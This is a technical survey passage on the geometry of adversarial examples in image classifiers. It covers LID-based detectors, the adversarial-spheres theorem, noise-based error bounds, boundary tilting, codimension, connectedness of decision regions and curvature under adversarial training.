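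| Confidence | MNIST, same | MNIST, mixture | CIFAR-10, same | CIFAR-10, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.56% | 44.75% | 89.17% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 53.83% | 44.75% | 65.35% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 36.79% | 31.14% | 43.18% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 31.45% | 31.85% | 43.31% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 48.89% | 39.21% | 40.38% | 41.65% |

At zero confidence on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues reproduced the earlier result almost exactly, with an AUC of 99.05%, but on MNIST their AUC was 89.19%, ten points below the original. Changing the norm also reduced detection. EAD, which partly minimises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, lowered detection on CIFAR-10 at zero confidence from 89% to 43% or 65%, depending on the rule used to select among the perturbations it found.

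The geometry of the softmax layer may explain part of the effect. Suppose a minibatch holds ten images from each of ten classes, all classified with near certainty, so their softmax outputs cluster at ten corners, one for each class. An adversarial image just past the boundary has outputs of about one half for two classes. Its 20 nearest neighbours are the images at those two corners, all about 0.71 away. If their distances range evenly from 0.69 to 0.71, the LID estimate is about 70. A clean image has nine neighbours at a distance of, say, 0.01 and the other eleven at 1.41, which gives an estimate of 0.45. A high-confidence adversarial image is also near a corner, but the wrong class's, so its estimate is just as low.

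That explanation is incomplete, because BIM-b typically goes well past the boundary and was among the easiest attacks to detect. The detector also uses the other layers, where clean and adversarial images may differ in other ways. Still, a logistic regression gives each layer's LID a single weight. If low-confidence images have unusually high LID at some layer and high-confidence ones do not, no single weight works well for both. This may be why training on the mixture made detection worse.

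Lu and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a different network. Some of the low detection rates are weak evidence against the detector, because the perturbations rarely fooled the target network. On CIFAR-10 at zero confidence, the detector flagged only 1% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the target network still classified 96% of the attack's images correctly. The results for EAD on MNIST at a confidence of 40 are stronger evidence against the detector. The target network classified fewer than 2% of those images correctly, and the detector caught only 31%.

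Ma and colleagues had tried to evade their own detector and almost always failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attributed that failure to the search procedure, not to the strength of the detector. They made high-confidence adversarial images without trying to evade the detector, and it still classified 97% of them as clean. They acknowledged that Ma and colleagues had not proposed LID as a defence, but asked whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

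The evidence suggests that the differences these statistics detect are a by-product of how attacks select points. Every attack selects particular points from the misclassified region around an image, and an attack that minimises distortion selects points just past the boundary. Other points in the same region can have different neighbours and lie at different distances from the boundary. A statistic that separates the output of known attacks from clean images therefore describes the points those attacks select, and may not describe every misclassified point nearby.

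### LID in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LID, often outside image classification. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists it among existing detectors of adversarial images. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks it through the layers of two speech models and repeats the claim that adversarial samples have abnormally high LID. But it also compares adversarial changes with benign ones of matched strength, which helps separate the effect of an attack from that of any disturbance. This control matters because high LID can also mark inputs that are unusual but not adversarial. *SupLID* (2025), for example, uses the same estimator to find unfamiliar objects in images.

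The result depends on what one measures distances between. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to text prompts and notes that the choice of representation and neighbourhood affects how well LID separates clean prompts from adversarial ones. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and predicted a difference in the opposite direction, with lower values for adversarial images. They reported detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10. In their basic comparison, however, they computed the loss from the true label, which the network predicts correctly for most clean images but not for successful adversarial ones. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the misclassification itself.

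In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) used intrinsic dimension to choose where to perturb a network during training, rather than to detect attacks. For one family of language models, they perturbed the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension and reported better robustness with 25–33% less GPU time.

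## Two spheres: a task whose ideal boundary is known

Nobody can write down the correct boundary between two classes of photographs, so researchers cannot compare it with the boundary a trained network learns. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by studying an artificial task whose correct boundary is known. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is also called *Adversarial Spheres*.

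The inputs are drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, half from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Any closed surface that runs between the two spheres classifies every point correctly. In the l2 norm, the best one is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 away from every input.

The best boundary is different in other norms. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) derived the best boundary between two such spheres for the l-infinity norm. With these radii, their formula puts it only 0.033 from the inner sphere where the coordinate axes cross that sphere. A classifier with the best possible protection against l-infinity perturbations would therefore be vulnerable to l2 perturbations less than a quarter as long as the ideal 0.15.

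### An accurate network with errors everywhere nearby

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, none of them repeated. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, so its true error rate is probably below about 1.5 in 10 million.

Next they searched for errors on the spheres themselves, using projected gradient descent from random starting points and rescaling each point to its original length after every step. Every point in the search was therefore a valid input with a known correct label, which no one can guarantee for a perturbed photograph. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

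The distance from an input to the nearest error and its distance to the decision boundary are different quantities. A perfect classifier has a boundary 0.15 from every input but makes no errors at any distance.

A plane through the centre cuts the two spheres in two concentric circles. In random planes, the network's boundary ran close to midway between the circles. But in a plane that contained an error found by a longer search, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. In a plane through two such errors, it misclassified the whole outer circle.

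With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although this does not prove that none exist. With 100 dimensions, the average distance levelled off at about 0.7 during training, and with 500 at about 0.18.

### Reading an ellipsoid from the parameters

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares the outputs of its 1,000 hidden units, adds them up, and then scales and shifts the total. After a suitable rotation of the axes, and up to a constant factor, its score is

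α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1.

The boundary is an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre. It separates the spheres if and only if it crosses every axis between 1 and 1.3, so we can check the whole boundary by checking that all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1. If even one coefficient falls outside this range, the network makes errors on one of the spheres.

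With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients were in range. With 1 million, the network again made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, yet most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives two counts, 325 and 394 out of 500, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹, and does not explain the difference.)

A network can be this accurate with so many wrong coefficients because its errors average out. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified if the sum of (αᵢ − 1)zᵢ² is positive. For a random point, this sum has a roughly normal distribution, which gives

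error rate ≈ Φ(μ/σ), with μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)².

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5. All 500 are then out of range, and the ellipsoid crosses every axis either inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. But μ is −100 and σ is 11.4, so the estimated error rate on the inner sphere is about 10⁻¹⁸. The normal approximation is unreliable so far out in the tail, and a direct calculation gives a rate below 10⁻³¹. The rate is so low because a random point's length is spread across all the axes, so the average coefficient, 0.8, determines where the boundary lies in that direction. This puts the boundary at a radius of about 1.12, between the two spheres.

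The nearest error in this example is still only about 0.36 from a typical point on the inner sphere. Random testing would never find it, but a local search would find it from almost any starting point. Only the coefficients show that the ellipsoid is wrong along every axis.

More training can introduce errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in range and then trained it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training lowers the loss by making the network more confident about typical points, and moving some coefficients out of range can increase that confidence.

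### Why rare errors lie close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small but nonzero error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most of its points. If it misclassifies a share μ of that sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 2.33.

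The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. In the plane, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area. The equivalent on a sphere is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. Of all error sets with the same area, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. Splitting the errors into scattered patches brings them closer to more points. The average distance for a cap is therefore an upper bound for any error set of that area.

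When the dimension n is large, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Most points lie near the equator, so this height is also roughly their distance to the cap.

In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere's area is a small patch around the pole, 1.27 away from the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share of the area comes within 0.10 of the equator. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

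To see how close real networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using four random starts for each combination of three designs and five training set sizes. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At every stage of training where they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. However, a search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than measured and somewhat further from the maximum. For the very accurate ReLU network, the maximum is at least 0.23, and the measured distance was 0.18.

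The theorem applies only to classifiers with a nonzero error rate, so it doesn't make errors inevitable. With enough training data, the quadratic network reached an error rate of exactly zero.

### From spheres to images

The theorem holds because the inputs cover the sphere evenly, so every cap of a given size reaches equally near its equator. Extending it to images would require assuming that any set containing, say, 1% of the images lies close to most of the others. This assumption doesn't depend on the network.

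MNIST doesn't satisfy it at the distances seen in practice. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the outermost 1% with a hyperplane. The average distance from a test image to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of test images, and the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that networks could become more robust on MNIST without first making fewer errors on ordinary digits.

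How widely the data is spread affects robustness even on a sphere. The 2023 paper *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* considers two classes on a sphere in 100 dimensions. A classifier can be quite robust when both classes occupy only small regions, even though the dimension is the same.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied similar reasoning to photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so they used the distribution of random noise around a single photograph, which is known.

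Suppose that the boundary is flat and at distance r from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation s. It exceeds r with probability p = Φ(−r/s), so

r = −s Φ⁻¹(p).

If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified at s = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary. The same flat geometry produces the √(d/m) law for random subspaces.

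Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most fell near the line for a flat boundary. They did not summarize the fit with a single score. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

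The formula can fit single images much less well. With noise at s = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would have turned 38% of the noisy copies into indris. The paper does not report this share.

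Rival classes can also have the opposite effect, making the formula underestimate the distance to the boundary. If ten flat boundaries each account for a tenth of the 1% error rate, each is 0.31 away, but the formula gives 0.23 because it uses only the total error rate.

Part of the argument holds for an error set of any shape. An isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within −sΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as the errors' total probability allows. Ford and colleagues found that all five networks were close to this limit.

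The guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean image. If a CIFAR-10 classifier were correct everywhere within 5.7 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond, about 1% of the noisy copies at s = 0.1 would be misclassified and half would be within 0.17 of an error, but the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest error. The claim that noise errors explain adversarial examples near clean images therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

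This failed for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations but had an accuracy of 78.2% in noise with s = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a naturally trained network. He et al. had seen a similar pattern on MNIST, where adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in the shortest direction but closer in random ones.

Where the boundary is roughly flat, by the formula, a network must misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at s = 0.1 to keep the boundary 0.5 away from that image. Training on noise falls far short of this. A CIFAR-10 network trained at s = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

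### Boundary tilting

The sphere theorem starts from a classifier's errors on its own data, while two other accounts start from the directions in which the data vary little or not at all.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a boundary can separate two classes well and still be tilted so that it lies very close to them. If the data vary very little in some direction, tilting the boundary in that direction changes few predictions, so training for accuracy does little to prevent it.

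They measured a linear classifier's tilt by the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees brings it about six times closer to the averages. If the data's variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of the variance in the original direction, this tilt changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

Their main example uses images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half. An image reaches its boundary only when the right half turns grey. That image is halfway between the classes, so there are no adversarial examples.

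Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier tilted by only 3 degrees. Without the penalty, it fitted all the corrupted images by tilting 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could change its predictions. If its boundary still passed midway between the class averages, the tilt reduced its distance from each average from about 34 to about 1.6.

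They saw the same effect with the digits 3 and 7, where weakening the penalty raised the angle from 4 to 83 degrees. In an extreme case, they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, which greatly magnified directions with almost no variance. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, and its adversarial examples were about 10⁻¹⁸ away from the original images.

These examples prove that accuracy alone puts no lower limit on the boundary distance, but not that tilting explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin offered that explanation only as a hypothesis, with overfitting as the cause of the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the hypothesis with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

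The two spheres are strong evidence against tilting as a general explanation. Their points vary equally in all 500 directions, so there is no direction of low variance for the boundary to tilt along. Overfitting is not the cause either, because the ReLU network never saw the same point twice and its loss on new points was below 10⁻⁹. Tilting may still matter for photographs, which have directions of very low variance.

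### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasize the codimension of the data manifold, which is the number of directions that lead off it. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d, the codimension is d − k. To resist every perturbation of length ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all d dimensions, but the training data lie only on the manifold at its centre.

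Their main example is a pair of concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The ideal boundary is always 1 away from both circles, and 1,000 training points on each circle cover them densely. Even so, naturally trained networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension grew.

They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle, and reported that nearly all of these angles were small. This is weak evidence in high dimensions, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a given circle. The table compares their figures with the share expected for random directions.

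| Codimension | Perturbations within 10 degrees | Random directions within 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The alignment is striking in codimensions 1 and 10, but in codimension 500 the perturbations are less aligned than random directions would be. The fall in robustness is better evidence for their account than the alignment is.

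Codimension can also weaken adversarial training, which protects a ball around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart, with training points dense enough for balls of radius 1 to cover both squares. By their bound, those balls fill at most 26% of the region within distance 1 of the squares in 12 dimensions, and at most 0.6% in 502. Adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable to perturbations shorter than 1, and more so as codimension increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors under the same attack.

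The spheres are again the hardest case for the theory. Each is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so its codimension is only 1, and the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found lay on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the spheres were under-sampled, and the distances between points support this. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point is typically about 1.2 from its nearest training point. In their circles example, by contrast, a network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it.

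The two experiments therefore involve different kinds of error, and neither rules out the other. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites work by Stutz and colleagues that makes a similar distinction, treating adversarial examples on the manifold as ordinary failures to generalise. For photographs, it is hard to tell how much each kind contributes because nobody knows exactly where the manifold is.

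Nearest-neighbour classifiers also need dense data to succeed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that they fail on the two spheres, because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell computed perturbations with an l-infinity length of 0.5 against an adversarially trained network. These reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. When they designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it fooled that classifier but not the network.

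## Paths and planes between distant images

The inputs that a network classifies as "puma" might form one connected region or thousands of separate regions, each around a few photographs. Measurements close to single images could look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers have followed paths from one photograph to another and mapped the predicted classes on planes that contain three photographs.

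### Joining two images by a path

A region is path-connected if a continuous curve inside it joins any two of its points. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) searched for such curves between pairs of images with the same predicted label. Their algorithm starts at the midpoint between the two images. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, the algorithm looks for the smallest perturbation that restores the shared label. It then checks whether the straight segments from this point to each image keep that label. If either segment fails, it repeats the procedure on both, so the path is a chain of straight segments.

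They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two photographs from the ImageNet validation set;
- a photograph and a picture of something else, which a small targeted perturbation had moved into the photograph's class;
- a photograph and an image of random noise, moved into the class in the same way.

For CaffeNet, the search found a path between every pair of images. The paths had ten anchor points on average but were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. Fawzi and colleagues reported similar results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

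A path that short has to stay close to the line. If two images are a distance L apart and the path swings out by h at the middle, its length is at least √(L² + 4h²), or about L(1 + 2h²/L²). An excess of 0.01% therefore limits h to about 0.7% of the distance between the images. That is not much more than DeepFool's perturbations on ImageNet, which averaged less than 0.3% of the image's norm. The nearby boundary that makes images easy to attack also makes these paths easy to repair, because a small change can return a misclassified point to its own class.

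However, the regions are not convex. A convex region contains every mixture of its points, but a random mixture of two photographs from the same region kept their label only about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more photographs kept it much less often.

### What a path proves

If a path between two points stays inside a region, the points lie in the same connected piece of that region. A failed search for such a path would not prove that they lie in different pieces, because the algorithm tries only certain paths and might miss a longer one.

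Fawzi and colleagues checked their paths only at discrete points, spaced at about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the average ImageNet photograph has a length of about 50,000. If two photographs are that far apart, the test points are 5 apart, while the noise experiments put CaffeNet's boundary about 50 from a typical image. A strip of another class 50 wide would be hard to miss, but one narrower than 5 could go unnoticed. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal certificate, but they considered the check conservative, especially for networks trained with penalties that limit the boundary's curvature.

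Even with perfect checks, 1,000 successful pairs would not show that a whole region is connected. With 1,000 classes, the sample contains only about one pair per class. Suppose that 0.1% of the photographs in every class lie in a piece separate from the rest. A random pair would then have one photograph in each piece 0.2% of the time, and there would still be about a 13% chance that all 1,000 pairs succeed. The first test could not detect a separate piece that contains no photographs. The experiment is good evidence that most photographs of a class lie in one connected piece, but it does not establish Fawzi and colleagues' conclusion that a single region contains all points with the same label.

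If one path joins a to b and another joins b to c, then a and c are in the same piece, so chains of paths can connect a whole set of images. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) applied this to the correctly classified ships in a test set. Of the straight lines between pairs of ships, 89% stayed within the class. The least connected ship had direct lines to 220 others, and chains of lines joined every pair. These figures do not establish the paper's conclusion that the ship region is star-shaped, which would require a single point with an unbroken straight line to every other point in the region.

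### Which way the boundary bends

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, for LeNet and for NiN, another convolutional network. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. The rest were biased towards negative values, an asymmetry that Fawzi and colleagues also saw on ImageNet.

The curvature in a tangent direction v of length 1 is

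κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. If F is the score of the image's own class minus the rival's, a negative κ means that the boundary wraps around the image. For the circle F = 25 − x₁² − x₂², the formula gives −2/10, or −1/5. With the scores the other way round, a negative κ means that the boundary bulges towards the image.

In the 2018 paper, the sign of the curvature depends on the normal vector and the position of the image. In the 2017 draft, Fawzi and colleagues used both orders of F. They also described the average curvature near natural images as negative in the text, but a table lists it as positive for 97% of the images for LeNet and 94% for NiN. The asymmetry is clear, but the sign alone is not enough to determine its direction.

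Noise experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the boundary bends around adversarial images just past it, which favours a bulge towards the natural image. Universal perturbations exploit a few shared directions in which the boundary instead wraps around natural images. These findings are compatible because the boundary can still curve the other way on average over thousands of directions.

An adversarial image just past the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the sign of the curvature flips. Fawzi and colleagues used this flip to build a detector, which reached more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet at its best threshold. It also recovered the original labels of 92% of the perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Like the detectors based on neighbourhood statistics, it became less accurate when the perturbations went well past the boundary.

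The curvature measurements may also explain why nearly straight paths work. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions in which the boundary was most curved across 100 training images. For LeNet, the projection of an adversarial perturbation onto their span had 64% of the perturbation's length on average, compared with 25% for random noise and only 10% for the difference between two photographs. A line from one photograph to another therefore runs mostly along directions in which the boundary is flat and the network is insensitive. (They measured this on CIFAR-10, though, and the paths on ImageNet.)

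### Networks that can only have connected regions

For some networks, connectedness is a theorem. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every class region of a feedforward network is connected if:

- no hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input;
- the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing;
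- the activation function's outputs cover all real numbers;
- the weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, meets the conditions on the activation function. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it sends all negative inputs to zero. For networks with one hidden layer, the third condition is unnecessary, so the result also covers activations with a limited range, such as the sigmoid. The result does not depend on how the network got its weights.

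The proof works backwards from the output. In the space of the last hidden layer, the points assigned to a class satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is always in one piece. Undoing the activation function changes the set's shape but keeps it in one piece. Undoing the linear step produces a copy of the set, extended along any directions that don't affect the step's output, and this is also in one piece. Repeating both steps back to the input space shows that the class's region there is in one piece too.

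The argument fails when a layer is wider than the input. The inputs then reach only a bent sheet within the layer's space, and a convex set can overlap that sheet in two separate pieces. This can happen with just one more unit than inputs. For example, a network with one input x can have two hidden units that apply leaky ReLU, with slope α for negative values, to x − 1 and −x − 1. The sum of their outputs is −2α whenever x is between −1 and 1, and higher everywhere else. If the network assigns a class when the sum exceeds −2α, that class's region consists of two separate pieces, x < −1 and x > 1.

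The other conditions matter too. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a ReLU network with two units in every layer that has a disconnected decision region. They also constructed a leaky ReLU network that narrows from two inputs to one unit and then widens to two. It predicts one class where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4, and the other class in the band between.

The theorem does not explain the ImageNet paths, because those networks use ReLU and convolutional networks often widen in their first layer. For example, applying 64 filters across a 32-by-32 colour image turns 3,072 values into 65,536. Such networks can have disconnected regions, so it is more informative that the search found a path for every pair.

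A connected decision region isn't always desirable. Nguyen and colleagues rotated a single MNIST digit 1 to make two classes, one with rotations of up to 5 degrees either way and the other with rotations of 15 to 20 degrees either way. The ideal region for the second class has two parts, but a leaky-ReLU network with 784 hidden units must join them. In the trained network, they found a path between the two parts through images that looked like the first class but were confidently assigned to the second. They argued that networks should be wide enough to keep such parts separate. Extra width makes separation possible, but adversarial examples are just as easy to find in networks far wider than this one.

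### Planes through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, sampled three CIFAR-10 training images at a time and coloured the plane through them by predicted class. To compare two networks, they calculated a reproducibility score, the share of points in a plane that both networks assign to the same class, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. The table gives the scores for pairs of networks that differ only in their training run. SGD and Adam are standard training algorithms, and SAM is added to such an algorithm to favour weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

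| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |

Convolutional networks of different designs also had similar regions, with or without skip connections. The regions of fully connected networks, MLP-Mixers and vision transformers differed from these and from one another. Somepalli and colleagues attributed the differences to each design's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn. Accuracy may explain part of the differences, since two transformers that each misclassify a quarter of the test images probably disagree about many ordinary images too.

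Wider convolutional networks generally agreed more between runs, but agreement did not rise steadily with width. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, then trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths, set by a parameter k that is 64 in the standard network. Test error peaked at k = 10, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit the training data. At that width, the planes broke up into many small patches that differed from run to run. At k = 4 and k = 64, the regions were smoother and more reproducible. With correct labels, the number of patches had a smaller peak at about k = 7.

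Beyond k = 10, the number of patches fell while the areas around mislabelled images grew, as measured by the distance to their edge in random directions. The wrong labels therefore did not cause the patches simply by forcing the network to create a small area around each mislabelled image. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that most of the fragmentation came from instability in training and was unnecessary for fitting the data.

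### What a plane misses

Two points in the same patch of a plane belong to the same connected piece of the region. Points in different patches may also belong to the same piece, because the patches can join outside the plane, just as a plane can intersect a ring doughnut in two separate discs. The number of patches is therefore not a reliable count of connected pieces. This limitation also applies to *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025), which links the number of regions to the gap between training and test performance but approximates that number in low-dimensional slices.

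Planes also make the boundary look farther away than it is. By the square-root law, the boundary in a random plane through a CIFAR-10 image is typically about √(3,072/2), or 39, times as far away as the nearest boundary point. A plane through three photographs isn't random, but the differences between photographs align even less with the sensitive directions than random noise does. An image can therefore appear deep inside its region even though the boundary is close to it in a direction outside the plane. Two networks could agree almost everywhere in these planes and still differ greatly in how far images are from the nearest boundary point. *SplineCam* (2023) computes such slices exactly, which removes the sampling error but not this limitation.

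In planes through images with shuffled pixels, Somepalli and colleagues found large, nearly uniform regions. They called this inevitable, citing a lemma that a smoothly varying network has almost constant output over most of the input space. But the lemma requires the output to change slowly. If a CIFAR-10 network's probability for a class falls from 1 to 0.5 within a distance of 0.2, its output changes too quickly for the lemma to guarantee anything useful. The uniform regions are therefore an observation about the networks they tested, and other networks might behave differently far from photographs.

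### Filling loops

A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A flat ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole cannot shrink this way. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether decision regions have this property. They joined four images of one predicted class into a loop, using Fawzi and colleagues' path algorithm, and then tried to fill the loop with a surface inside the region.

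They built the surface from four-sided patches. A patch passed if every point on a grid across it had the right label, or if its four corners did and its diameter was at most half a grey level per pixel. They divided any other patch into four and moved any new corners with the wrong label back into the class. They tried one loop for each of the 1,000 classes on each of six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and filled all 6,000 loops.

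On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had to adjust the random networks' scores, because one such network gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The unfilled loops show that the method doesn't succeed automatically, but they don't prove that there are holes, because the search stopped when it reached its limit.

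Only some kinds of holes can trap a loop. In three dimensions, a loop can slip off a ball but not off an infinitely long pole. In n dimensions, an obstacle has to extend through about n − 2 dimensions to trap a loop. An isolated pocket of another class would not trap one, and this test is not designed to find such pockets.

Swaminathan and Akgün also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but wrongly filled it when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, half a grey level per pixel is an l2 length of about 194, nearly four times the estimated distance from a typical photograph to CaffeNet's boundary. The smallest patches could therefore contain misclassified points, and a denser check of two surfaces found 6 among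 8,450 samples. With a limit four times as strict, an l2 length of about 49, the method filled 118 of 121 loops, and the repair step failed on the other three.

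## How adversarial training changes curvature and margins

Adversarial training moves errors farther from images, as Gilmer and colleagues found on MNIST. Researchers have also measured how sharply the loss bends around an image after this training and how far the boundary moves in different directions.

### Why a curved loss shortens an attack

The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the prediction changes once the loss passes ln 2, or about 0.69, because both classes then have probability one half. An attacker therefore has to raise the loss ℓ by some fixed amount c. For a small step r,

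ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature of the loss along its main directions. If the curvature along r is positive, the slope gets steeper on the way, and the loss rises by more than the gradient predicts.

In one dimension, with a slope of 1 and c = 1, the attacker needs a step of length 1 if the loss is a straight line. If the second derivative is 4, a step of 0.5 is enough, because the slope contributes 0.5 to the rise in loss and the curvature contributes ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the second derivative is 40, a step of 0.2 is enough, and the curvature accounts for four fifths of the rise.

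Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, extended this calculation to many dimensions. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of H and the quadratic approximation holds, the shortest successful perturbation has length at least

(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

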